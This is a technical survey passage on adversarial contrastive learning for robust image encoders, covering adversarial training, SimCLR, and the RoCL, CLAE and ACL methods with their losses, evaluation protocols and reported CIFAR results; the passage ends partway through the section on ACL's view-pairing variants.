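# Adversarial contrastive learning: algorithms for robust pretraining without labels

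## Adversarial training, contrastive learning and how a label-free encoder is tested

Adversarial contrastive learning is a family of methods for training a neural network on images without class labels, so that small malicious changes to an image barely alter the network's output. The network is an encoder, which turns an image into a feature vector, a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers. This label-free stage is called pretraining, and a practitioner later places a classifier on top of the encoder. The methods combine two older techniques. Adversarial training makes image classifiers harder to fool but needs a class label for every training image. Contrastive learning produces good features from unlabelled images, though those features have almost no resistance to attack. RoCL and ACL, two of the first such methods, date from 2020.

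Labels are expensive, and earlier theoretical work showed that a network needs significantly more examples to generalise robustly than to generalise in the ordinary sense. *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which introduced ACL, builds on that result. Qi and Shah (2022) point out in their survey, *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks*, that the harder training examples used in adversarial pretraining can also improve accuracy on clean images, but RoCL, ACL and their successors aim mainly at resistance to attack.

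### Adversarial perturbations and adversarial training

Take a classifier that computes a score $g_k$ for each of $K$ classes and puts an image $x$ in its correct class $c$. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define an adversarial example as a second image $z$ that satisfies

$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad d(x,z) \le \varepsilon, \qquad z \in [0,1]^d .$$

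An adversarial example for an image $x$ is a valid image $z$, with every value between 0 and 1, that lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ and that the classifier gets wrong. The difference between $z$ and $x$ is the adversarial perturbation, and the set of images within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ is the threat model.

Work on robust pretraining usually measures distance by the largest change to any single value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm) and sets $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Image files store each colour channel of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each number by up to eight, independently of the others. Some papers write this limit as 8 or 0.031. It is a rough stand-in for "looks the same to a person", but changes this small are enough to defeat an undefended classifier completely. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised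 Contrastive Learning* (the RoCL paper), trained a ResNet-18 (an 18-layer convolutional network, the usual encoder in this literature) with labels on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Its accuracy was 92.82% on clean test images and 0.00% on attacked ones.

The standard defence comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They state the training problem as a contest between two optimisations:

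$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_{\mathrm{CE}}(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the class label and $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ for the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The inner maximisation looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to make the loss small even under that perturbation.

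Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point within the limit and repeats the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B(x,\varepsilon)}\Big( x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^{t}} L_{\mathrm{CE}}(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big) \Big).$$

Each step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, with the weights held fixed. It then moves every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ brings any value beyond the limit back to it. For CIFAR-10, the training attack took seven steps of two levels each. The training algorithm then updates the weights on the perturbed images as if they were ordinary ones.

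Training against a single large step does not work at this limit because the network overfits to that narrow set of perturbations and shows no robustness to PGD. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found many separate maxima with very similar loss values. This suggests that one run usually finds a perturbation nearly as damaging as any a gradient-based attacker could find, which supports training against the multi-step attack. Their wide CIFAR-10 network scored 45.8% under a 20-step attack and 87.3% on clean images, compared with 95.2% on clean images for the same architecture after ordinary training.

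Both formulas use the label $y$. In the PGD update, it determines the direction of the attack, which pushes the prediction away from the correct answer. In the outer minimisation, it is the target the model is trained to predict. Without $y$, neither step has a defined loss.

TRADES, a 2019 variant of adversarial training by Zhang and colleagues, needs the label for only one of its two loss terms, the cross-entropy on the clean image. The other term, which has an adjustable weight, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) between the network's class probabilities for the clean image and for its adversarial counterpart. In the ResNet-18 tests of Kim and colleagues, Mądry's training gave 81.63% clean and 44.50% robust accuracy, while TRADES gave 77.03% and 48.01%. The divergence term could be computed on unlabelled images. On its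 own, however, it is perfectly minimised by a useless network that gives the same output for every image, so the loss also needs a term that separates different images, which in TRADES is the cross-entropy with the label.

### SimCLR and the contrastive loss

Contrastive learning pushes the representations of different images apart by treating each image as its own class. RoCL and ACL both build on SimCLR, the method from *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020).

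A training step begins with a batch of $N$ images. SimCLR makes two randomly altered copies, or views, of each image, giving $2N$ views. For each view, it crops a region of the image and enlarges it to full size, sometimes mirrors it, and distorts its colours, sometimes turning it grey. The original method also blurs the images, but Kim and colleagues omit blurring in their version for CIFAR-10. Two views of the same image form a positive pair, and the $2(N-1)$ views of other images in the batch are negatives for each of them. The RoCL and ACL experiments both use batches of 512 images, so each view has one positive and 1,022 negatives.

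The encoder $f$ turns every view into a feature vector $h$. A second, much smaller network, the projector $g$, turns $h$ into a vector $z$ of 128 numbers. SimCLR compares these vectors by cosine similarity, $\mathrm{sim}(u,v) = u^\top v / (\|u\|\|v\|)$, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For a view $i$ whose positive is $j$, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1,\,k \neq i}^{2N} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)} .$$

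SimCLR averages this loss over every view in the batch and updates the encoder and projector together. The loss is an ordinary cross-entropy for identifying which of the other $2N-1$ views came from the same image, a label-free task called instance discrimination. An encoder that produced the same vector for every image would do no better than chance, with a loss of $\ln 1023 \approx 6.9$ for a batch of 512 images. The collapse that ruins the divergence term in TRADES is therefore a poor solution here.

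The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the most similar negatives count. Suppose a view has similarity 0.9 with its positive and 0.4 with some negative. At $\tau = 0.5$, the positive outweighs that negative by a factor of about 2.7. At $\tau = 0.1$, the factor is about 148, so only negatives nearly as similar as the positive still matter. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Chen and colleagues obtained 64.4% accuracy with $\tau = 0.1$ and 58.0% with $\tau = 1$.

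Papers on robust pretraining call this loss either NT-Xent or InfoNCE. Chen and colleagues called it NT-Xent, for normalised temperature-scaled cross-entropy. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) writes the same loss as the average of two InfoNCE losses, with the two views of an image swapping roles. The formulas differ in whether the positive pair also appears in the denominator, as it does in SimCLR. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) derives a version without it from a supervised objective, and identifies that version with the "decoupled" contrastive loss that Yeh and colleagues had already proposed.

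Two of SimCLR's design choices matter for later work on robust pretraining. The first is strong augmentation, which is necessary because random crops of one photograph tend to share the same colours. Without colour distortion, a network can match views by their colour histograms and learn little else. Raising the strength of the distortion from one eighth to full and adding blur lifted SimCLR's ImageNet accuracy from 59.6% to 64.5%, while the same change lowered a supervised network's accuracy from 77.0% to 75.4%. The second is discarding the projector after pretraining. The features $h$ that enter the projector gave accuracy more than ten points higher than the vectors $z$ that leave it, apparently because the loss removes from $z$ anything that varies between views. When Chen and colleagues trained small networks to predict how far an image had been rotated, the networks were right 67.6%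 of the time from $h$ and 25.6% from $z$, compared with 25% for guessing.

Contrastive pretraining alone does not protect an encoder against an attacker. Kim and colleagues measured 91.25% clean accuracy for a SimCLR-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but 0.63% under PGD at 8/255. Random crops and colour shifts sample the changes an image might plausibly undergo, whereas PGD searches for the worst change allowed. Like cross-entropy, the contrastive loss has a gradient with respect to the pixels, but it needs no class label. Qi and Shah write supervised adversarial training and its contrastive counterpart in matching notation, and the contrastive version replaces cross-entropy with the contrastive loss in both the inner maximisation and the outer minimisation. PGD then produces an instance-wise attack, a perturbation that stops the encoder's output from identifying which image it received.

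### Three ways to test an encoder

Measuring robust accuracy requires a classifier, but a pretrained encoder only produces features. Researchers therefore test the encoder by using labels to train a classifier on top of it. *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Luo, Wang and Wang, 2023) reports three protocols for doing this.

| Protocol | Training images for the classifier | Weights that change | Class labels |
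|---|---|---|---|
| Standard linear fine-tuning (SLF) | Clean | Linear classifier | Whole labelled training set |
| Adversarial linear fine-tuning (ALF) | Adversarial | Linear classifier | Whole labelled training set |
| Adversarial full fine-tuning (AFF) | Adversarial | Linear classifier and encoder | Whole labelled training set |

On CIFAR-10 all three normally use the same 50,000 labels, and the pretraining uses none. They differ in how much of the network the labels can change. A ResNet-18 ends in 512 features, so a linear classifier for ten classes has 5,130 adjustable weights, while the encoder under it has about eleven million. Kim and colleagues call SLF "linear evaluation" and ALF "robust linear evaluation". ALF uses the ordinary supervised attack, in which PGD raises the cross-entropy of the true class.

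SLF tests the pretraining most directly. The encoder stays frozen and the classifier trains only on clean images, so any robustness must come from the features the encoder learned in pretraining. SLF can still underrate an encoder, because a classifier trained on clean images may rely on the features that are easiest to disturb. With the same weights, Kim and colleagues' encoder scored 40.27% robust accuracy under SLF and 47.69% under ALF. Its clean accuracy fell from 83.71% under SLF to 80.43% under ALF.

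AFF is a different kind of test because it is itself supervised adversarial training, starting from the pretrained encoder. Jiang and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 with the TRADES loss for 25 epochs (passes through the training set). A network that started from random weights reached 49.36% robust accuracy, and one that started from an ACL encoder reached 52.82%. Pretraining therefore added 3.46 points to what labelled training achieved alone.

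Luo and colleagues show this levelling effect in a comparison of five methods that use only CIFAR-10 images (RoCL, ACL, AdvCL, DynACL and DynACL++). The methods' robust accuracies range from 26.12% to 46.46% under SLF, but only from 45.02% to 50.54% under AFF. The best method also changes, from DynACL++ under SLF to DynACL under AFF. AFF is the relevant figure for someone who has all the labels and plans to fine-tune the whole network, but it is weak evidence about what an encoder learned without labels.

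Pretraining helps far more when labels are scarce. Jiang and colleagues compared UAT++, a semi-supervised form of adversarial training, with a similar procedure that starts from an ACL encoder. With labels for 10% of CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 50.43% without pretraining and 51.09% with it. With labels for 1%, about 500 images, it was 30.46% without pretraining and 50.67% with it.

### Why PGD and AutoAttack figures do not mix

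Robust accuracy is measured under a particular attack. It can only overstate the true figure, because the attack may miss adversarial examples that exist. The number of attack steps also affects the result. One network from Mądry and colleagues scored 50.0% under seven-step PGD but 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

Croce and Hein identified two reasons why PGD can fail badly. One is its fixed step size, which the user has to choose and strongly affects the outcome. The other is the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the class scores by a large constant can produce this condition without changing any of the classifier's decisions or making it safer. In one published CIFAR-10 defence, the gradient was zero for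 almost every pixel value, and dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make PGD work again.

AutoAttack, their remedy, is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that halve their own step size when progress stalls, one using cross-entropy and the other a form of the difference-of-logits ratio,

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{g_y - \max_{i\neq y} g_i}{g_{(1)} - g_{(3)}},$$

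where $g_{(1)}$ and $g_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest class scores. Any constant that multiplies the scores cancels between numerator and denominator, so inflating them no longer helps. The other two are FAB, another gradient-based attack, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the classifier, up to 5,000 times per image. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four fail. Croce and Hein retested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, and for 13 models the reduction exceeded 10%. They recommend it as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it finds every adversarial example.

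For contrastive encoders the discrepancy is smaller, but still large enough to change a ranking. Luo and colleagues tested the same ACL encoder with both attacks and obtained 40.44% under 20-step PGD and 37.62% under AutoAttack. The corresponding figures were 48.40% and 45.04% for DynACL, and 49.21% and 46.46% for DynACL++. Because the gap varies between encoders, subtracting a fixed amount from a PGD figure does not give the AutoAttack figure. Comparing DynACL's PGD figure with DynACL++'s AutoAttack figure makes DynACL appear about two points better, although DynACL++ scores higher under both attacks.

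### Robust pretraining before contrastive learning

Pretext tasks supplied substitute labels for adversarial training before contrastive learning did. These self-supervised tasks are artificial puzzles whose answers come from the image itself. *Adversarial Robustness* (2020), the immediate precursor of RoCL and ACL, applied adversarial training to them. In one task, Selfie, the algorithm masks out patches of an image and the network has to pick the correct patch for a masked position. The identity of the removed patch can then replace $y$ in both of Mądry's formulas. In other tasks, the network predicts the angle by which an image has been rotated, or how the pieces of a jigsaw have been rearranged. Supervised fine-tuning follows, with the encoder either fixed or updated.

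Jiang and colleagues credit this work with the first general-purpose robust pretrained models, but in their AFF comparison the benefit was slight. Starting from a Selfie encoder gave 49.83% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, less than half a point above starting from random weights. On CIFAR-100, it gave 24.75%, against 23.07% from random weights. *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness* (2021) reported similarly mixed results with rotation and jigsaw tasks. Adversarial pretraining helped when plain adversarial training followed, but brought no significant benefit when the later training also included a self-supervised task.

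The tasks themselves are probably part of the weakness. Chen and colleagues argue that hand-designed puzzles limit how general the resulting features can be, and the clean ImageNet results of the time support this. A linear classifier reached 55.4% accuracy on features from rotation prediction, using a network of 86 million weights, and 69.3% on features from SimCLR, using 24 million. The precursor also left open whether an encoder could be robust before any labelled adversarial training. Kim and colleagues base RoCL's claim to novelty on this point, since earlier work had used self-supervision as a preliminary to supervised adversarial training, and they report their encoder's robustness under SLF.

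## Perturbations that make one image look like another: RoCL

RoCL (robust contrastive learning) adapts adversarial training to unlabelled images by using each image's identity in place of a class label. Kim and colleagues keep the two nested optimisations of Mądry and colleagues. The inner optimisation searches for a small perturbation that makes an image's representation resemble that of another image in the batch. The outer one trains the encoder to match the perturbed image with clean views of the same image.

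### The instance-wise attack

As in SimCLR, two random augmentations $t$ and $t'$ turn an image $x$ into the views $t(x)$ and $t'(x)$. RoCL then runs PGD on $t(x)$:

$$t(x)^{i+1} = \Pi_{B(t(x),\varepsilon)}\Big( t(x)^{i} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{t(x)^{i}} L_{\mathrm{con}}(t(x)^{i}, \{t'(x)\}, \{t(x)_{\mathrm{neg}}\})\big)\Big).$$

$L_{\mathrm{con}}$ is SimCLR's contrastive loss. Its first argument is the anchor, the view whose partner the network has to identify; the second is the positive, and the third is the set of negatives. Apart from the loss, the update is the same as in the supervised attack. The attack starts from an augmented view, so the same photograph gives a different adversarial image each time it is used. The appendix gives a perturbation limit of 0.0314 (8/255), a step size of 0.007, and seven steps. The main text of Kim and colleagues' paper prints a minus sign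 in place of the plus, which would lower the loss instead of raising it. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed this out, and the appendix gives the algorithm with the correct sign.

A batch small enough to work by hand shows what the attack does. Let the temperature be 0.5, and let the anchor have similarity 0.8 to its positive and 0.2 and 0.0 to two negatives. The loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{0.8/0.5}}{e^{0.8/0.5}+e^{0.2/0.5}+e^{0/0.5}} = -\log\frac{4.95}{4.95+1.49+1.00} \approx 0.41 .$$

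Suppose PGD then alters the anchor so that its similarity to the positive drops to 0.3, while its similarities to the negatives rise to 0.6 and 0.1. The loss becomes

$$-\log\frac{e^{0.3/0.5}}{e^{0.3/0.5}+e^{0.6/0.5}+e^{0.1/0.5}} = -\log\frac{1.82}{1.82+3.32+1.22} \approx 1.25 .$$

Before the attack, the network gives the correct partner a probability of 67%. Afterwards, it gives the correct partner 29% and the first negative 52%, so it matches the image with the wrong photograph.

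This calculation does not use class labels, so a successful instance-wise attack may leave a classifier's prediction unchanged. About a tenth of the images in a CIFAR-10 batch share the anchor's class, and moving one cat image's features towards another's raises the contrastive loss without making the image look any less like a cat. Training against such attacks can still protect a classifier, because the encoder has to keep its features steady whichever way the attack pushes them. If the features barely move, a linear classifier's scores cannot change by much.

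### The training objective

For the outer minimisation, the clean view $t(x)$ becomes the anchor, and the adversarial view joins $t'(x)$ in the set of positives $P$. With $N$ for the set of negatives and $z$ for the projector's output, the main loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{RoCL}} = -\log\frac{\sum_{p\in P}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,z_p)/\tau)}{\sum_{p\in P}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,z_p)/\tau)+\sum_{n\in N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,z_n)/\tau)}, \qquad P=\{t'(x),\,t(x)^{\mathrm{adv}}\}.$$

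A second term uses the adversarial view as the anchor:

$$L_{\mathrm{total}} = L_{\mathrm{RoCL}} + \lambda\, L_{\mathrm{con}}\big(t(x)^{\mathrm{adv}}, \{t'(x)\}, \{t(x)_{\mathrm{neg}}\}\big).$$

This is the loss the attack has just maximised. RoCL sets $\lambda = 1/256$, averages the total loss over the batch, and updates the encoder and projector together.

The main loss is weaker as a defence because it adds the two positives inside the logarithm, so a good clean match removes most of the benefit of improving the adversarial one. In the earlier example, the clean anchor has a positive at 0.8 and negatives at 0.2 and 0.0. Adding an adversarial positive at 0.3 lowers the loss from 0.41 to 0.31, even though the new positive is a poor match. Raising the adversarial view's similarity from 0.3 to 0.8 would then lower the loss by only 0.09, compared with 0.45 if the adversarial view were the only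 positive.

The second term has no clean positive to compensate, but its weight is tiny, so the loss of 1.25 after the attack contributes only about 0.005 to the total. Even so, the choice of positive in this term mattered a great deal in Kim and colleagues' tests, which ran for 500 epochs instead of the usual 1,000 and so gave somewhat lower scores than the main results. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 36.71% with $t'(x)$ as the positive and 29.97% with $t(x)$, the view from which the attack started. On CIFAR-100 the same change lowered it from 17.56% to 14.18%. Values of $\lambda$ between 1/16 and 1/512 gave accuracies between 35.12% and 38.05%, with the best at 1/256.

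It is hard to see how a term with so little weight could have such a large effect. One reviewer complained that the term appeared only in the appendix, with no explanation of why it was there, and that the method seemed somewhat sensitive to $\lambda$. Another asked why RoCL needs two positives when the adversarial view alone might be enough, and requested an ablation. The arithmetic above suggests this was a good question, but later work has often kept both positives. For example, *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) makes SimCLR robust by treating the augmented view and its PGD counterpart as positives.

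The second of these reviewers also doubted that SimCLR could work with batches of 256, since it normally needs thousands of images per batch. The training command that Kim and colleagues published sets a batch size of 256 and uses two GPUs, which presumably accounts for the batch size of 512 in the final paper. Larger batches did not consistently improve RoCL's robust accuracy. With $\lambda$ fixed at 1/256, it was 36.86% for batches of 256, 38.05% for 512 and 34.98% for 1,024. The best $\lambda$ varies with batch size, though, so the last figure may reflect a poor setting of $\lambda$.

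### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Kim and colleagues trained the encoder with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations only, but tested it against $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ perturbations. The $\ell_2$ distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes to the image, and the $\ell_1$ distance is the sum of the absolute changes. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an $\ell_1$ distance of about 96. An $\ell_1$ limit of 12 allows much less total change, but the attacker can concentrate it on a few pixels. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

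| Training | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | $\ell_\infty$ 16/255 | $\ell_2$ 0.25 | $\ell_2$ 0.5 | $\ell_1$ 7.84 | $\ell_1$ 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised | 92.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 20.77 | 12.96 | 28.47 | 15.56 |
| Mądry's adversarial training | 81.63 | 44.50 | 14.47 | 72.26 | 59.26 | 66.74 | 55.74 |
| TRADES | 77.03 | 48.01 | 22.55 | 68.07 | 57.93 | 62.93 | 53.79 |
| SimCLR, SLF | 91.25 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 15.30 | 2.08 | 41.49 | 25.76 |
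| RoCL, SLF | 83.71 | 40.27 | 9.55 | 66.39 | 63.82 | 79.21 | 76.17 |
| RoCL, ALF | 80.43 | 47.69 | 15.53 | 68.30 | 66.19 | 77.31 | 75.05 |

The increase from 0.63% to 40.27% is RoCL's main achievement. Both figures are for SLF, so the whole difference comes from the pretraining. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer accepted Kim and colleagues' paper for this reason, considering it the first successful demonstration that unsupervised training can produce robust models. One reviewer found the phrase "without any labels" imprecise, since the linear classifier still needs labels, and preferred to say that RoCL learns robust features without labels.

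The comparison with supervised methods is less favourable than the paper's text suggests. Kim and colleagues write that RoCL outperforms Mądry's adversarial training and comes close to TRADES, but two reviewers objected that it trails both under SLF. The claim holds for ALF on a ResNet-18, but not on the larger ResNet-50, where RoCL reached 45.33%, Mądry's training 46.76% and TRADES 53.49%. On CIFAR-100, RoCL scored 26.27% under ALF, ahead of Mądry's training at 20.09% and TRADES at 17.94%. RST, a semi-supervised method that adds a larger pool of unlabelled images to the labelled data, scored 56.57% on CIFAR-10, higher than all three.

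One reviewer also objected to judging robustness with a linear classifier. The reviewer saw some sense in that test for ordinary features, but argued that robustness matters for a finished system on a particular task, and wanted more fine-tuning results. The fine-tuning results in the paper are weak. A ResNet-18 pretrained with RoCL and then fine-tuned with Mądry's training scored 40.77%, below the 44.50% of a network trained that way from scratch. With TRADES the figures were 43.85% and 48.01%. The pretrained network did better than the networks trained from scratch only when fine-tuning also kept a self-supervised loss, scoring 49.66%. Without that loss, the robustness that RoCL's features show under SLF did not produce a better fully trained classifier.

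RoCL's advantage looks large on the unseen attacks. At an $\ell_1$ limit of 12, it scored 76.17%, about 20 points above either supervised method. At an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, it led by more than four points, though at 0.25 it was behind both. Kim and colleagues conclude that suppressing distortion in the features is a more fundamental defence than training with labels against one kind of attack.

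Two results in the table are reasons not to read so much into these columns. The $\ell_1$ attack is not very strong, since it leaves an undefended SimCLR encoder with 25.76% accuracy. And doubling the $\ell_2$ limit from 0.25 lowers accuracy by 13 points for Mądry's network but by fewer than three for RoCL's, an oddly small drop given that RoCL's had lost 17 points at 0.25. PGD may have stalled on the RoCL encoder, as it can when the step size suits the network badly. Later comparisons also narrowed the claim. In *Adversarial Contrastive Learning by Permuting Cluster Assignments* (2022), ACL beat RoCL on $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, and the paper's own method, SwARo, did substantially better on $\ell_1$.

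Kim and colleagues also tested black-box attacks, in which the attacker builds adversarial images against one network and tries them on another. On images built against Mądry's network at 8/255, RoCL scored 66.76% and TRADES 60.73%. On images built against TRADES, RoCL scored 77.33% and Mądry's network 77.48%. A reviewer asked what would happen if the images were built against RoCL instead. If those images also failed to fool the supervised networks, the result would show only that supervised and unsupervised training produce different features.

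To test transfer, Kim and colleagues froze an encoder pretrained on one dataset and trained a linear classifier on another. They compared their results with earlier ones from Shafahi and colleagues, who transferred a supervised, adversarially trained network.

| Pretraining → test | Method | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | Supervised transfer | 72.05 | 17.70 |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | RoCL | 73.93 | 18.62 |
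| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | Supervised transfer | 41.59 | 11.63 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | RoCL | 45.84 | 15.33 |

RoCL outperforms the supervised results in every pair, and with a smaller network, since the supervised results come from a wide ResNet. Its robust accuracy after transfer is still low. On CIFAR-10, an encoder pretrained on the same dataset had a robust accuracy of 40.27%, and one pretrained on CIFAR-100 had less than half of that. A reviewer also said that the two datasets are too similar to make a good test of transfer.

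Reviewers found some of RoCL's experimental settings unclear. One asked why the main text gives 16/255 for training when supervised methods use 8/255. The appendix lists 8/255, so the main text is probably wrong. The number of steps in the test attack makes little difference. RoCL scored 40.27% under 20 steps of PGD, 39.80% under 40 and 39.74% under 100. Adding steps to one attack is no substitute for testing with a different one, and *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE* (2022) later retested RoCL with AutoAttack. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025), most studies of robustness in contrastive learning still use datasets of small images, such as CIFAR-10, and rely mainly on PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single gradient step.

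### Which loss the attack should raise

Instead of the contrastive loss, the attack can use the gradient of any measure of distance between the features of two views to guide PGD. Kim and colleagues tried three alternatives.

| Loss raised by the attack | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | $\ell_\infty$ 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 83.71 | 40.27 | 9.55 |
| Mean squared error | 88.35 | 40.12 | 7.88 |
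| Manhattan distance | 84.40 | 21.05 | 1.65 |
| Cosine similarity | 73.49 | 9.30 | 0.06 |

Kim and colleagues call the contrastive loss the most effective. At 8/255 it beats mean squared error by 0.15 points of robust accuracy, but mean squared error gives 4.64 points more clean accuracy, a tradeoff many users would prefer. A mean squared error attack only pushes a view away from its positive and uses no negatives. Later methods that drop negatives depend on attacks of this kind.

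The failure of cosine similarity is puzzling. For vectors of length one, squared distance equals two minus twice the cosine similarity, so both attacks would take the same signed gradient steps. The gap between 40.12% and 9.30% must then come from the lengths of the vectors or from an implementation detail.

Which view the attack pushes away from matters much less. In the 500-epoch runs, attacking relative to $t'(x)$ gave 36.71%, compared with 34.93% for $t(x)$. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 17.56% and 17.42%. Both views show the same photograph, and Kim and colleagues argue that matching this identity is what the method needs.

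### Averaging predictions over random transformations

RoCL trains the encoder to place all augmented versions of an image close together, and Kim and colleagues tried to exploit this at test time. Their transformation-smoothed classifier applies random augmentations to the test image, classifies each version and returns the most frequent answer:

$$S(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\,l(f(t(x))) = c\,\}\big],$$

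where $f$ is the encoder, $l$ the linear classifier and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the two sides agree and 0 otherwise. With 30 random versions per image, PGD accuracy at 8/255 rose from 40.27% to 52.58%, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 83.71% to 84.11%. The same procedure lifted TRADES by less, from 48.01% to 52.73%.

A reviewer suspected that the smoothing hid the gradient from the attacker without making the classifier any safer. A perturbation fitted to one version of an image may stop working after a new crop and colour shift, so an attack that ignores the randomness will be weaker than it could be. The reviewer asked for a test with expectation over transformation, in which the attacker averages the gradient over many random transformations to find a perturbation that works on most of them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had used this technique in 2018 to break defences of this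 type.

Kim and colleagues report that an averaging attack reduced the smoothed classifier's accuracy to 33.24%, below the 40.27% that the same encoder reached under ordinary PGD without smoothing. The twelve-point gain came from using an attack poorly matched to the smoothed classifier, and the classifier's high scores on $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks may be inflated for the same reason.

### CLAE: adversarial views for the sake of accuracy

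*Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples* (Ho and Vasconcelos, 2020) introduced CLAE at the same conference as RoCL. Like RoCL, CLAE perturbs views to raise the contrastive loss and then trains on them, but it aims for accuracy on clean images. Ho and Vasconcelos state that their goal is to learn better representations, not to make the encoder resistant to attack. They consider random augmentation too easy and use the attack to produce harder positives and negatives.

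The attack itself differs from RoCL's in one respect that follows from this aim. RoCL's formula perturbs each view to raise that view's own loss. CLAE takes the gradient of the loss summed over the whole batch of $B$ images:

$$x_k^{\mathrm{adv}} = x_k + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_{x_k}\sum_{i=1}^{B} L_{\mathrm{con}}(x_i)\Big).$$

View $k$ is the positive for its own image and a negative for every other image in the batch. The perturbation therefore moves it away from its partner and towards the images the network might confuse it with. CLAE takes a single FGSM step, then adds the adversarial loss to the ordinary contrastive loss with equal weight. It keeps separate batch normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images.

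The accuracy gains are small. With SimCLR and a perturbation limit of 0.03, the accuracy of a linear classifier went from 83.27% to 83.32% on CIFAR-10, which is within the margin of error, and from 53.79% to 55.52% on CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it went from 40.11% to 41.62%. An encoder pretrained on 100 ImageNet classes beat its SimCLR counterpart on seven of eight other datasets, by at most 1.7 points. Of the four NeurIPS reviewers of *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples* (2020), one called the CIFAR-10 gain trivial, two doubted whether the benefit would extend to larger datasets, and none asked for robust accuracy.

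CLAE's use of FGSM also suits its goal of clean accuracy better than it would suit RoCL's goal of robustness. When Ho and Vasconcelos replaced FGSM with the stronger PGD attack, clean accuracy fell slightly. PGD is the better choice for robustness, since Mądry and colleagues had found that training against a single large step, as FGSM takes, gives no protection against PGD.

Ho and Vasconcelos found that their perturbations lowered a downstream classifier's accuracy by only 20%, far less than supervised attacks did. They attribute this to the changing set of images in each batch, which makes the direction of the attack uncertain. By contrast, Kim and colleagues' class-based PGD cut a SimCLR encoder's accuracy to 0.63%. The two attacks differ in strength as well as loss, but testing with only label-free perturbations would make an undefended encoder look much safer than it is.

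## Which views to perturb, and separate normalisation for clean and adversarial images: ACL

RoCL perturbs only one view of each image. Jiang and colleagues presented ACL (adversarial contrastive learning) at the same NeurIPS conference. ACL uses the same kind of attack, but its three variants differ in which views PGD perturbs. The most successful variant contrasts clean views with each other and perturbed views with each other. It works well only if the encoder normalises clean and perturbed images separately, and researchers disagree about why.

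### Three ways to pair the views

All three variants start from SimCLR's two augmented views of an image, $\tilde{x}_i$ and $\tilde{x}_j$.

Adversarial-to-adversarial (A2A) perturbs both views, so the encoder has to match $\tilde{x}_i+\delta_i$ with $\tilde{x}_j+\delta_j$ and never trains on an unperturbed image. Jiang and colleagues suspected that this was too aggressive, and simple geometry supports their suspicion. If a perturbation can turn an image's feature vector by up to 10 degrees, perturbing both views can push their vectors 20 degrees further apart, although an attacker of the finished classifier can perturb only the one image they submit.

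Adversarial-to-standard (A2S) perturbs $\tilde{x}_i$ and leaves $\tilde{x}_j$ clean. Its whole loss is close to the second term of RoCL's objective, which RoCL gives a tiny weight.

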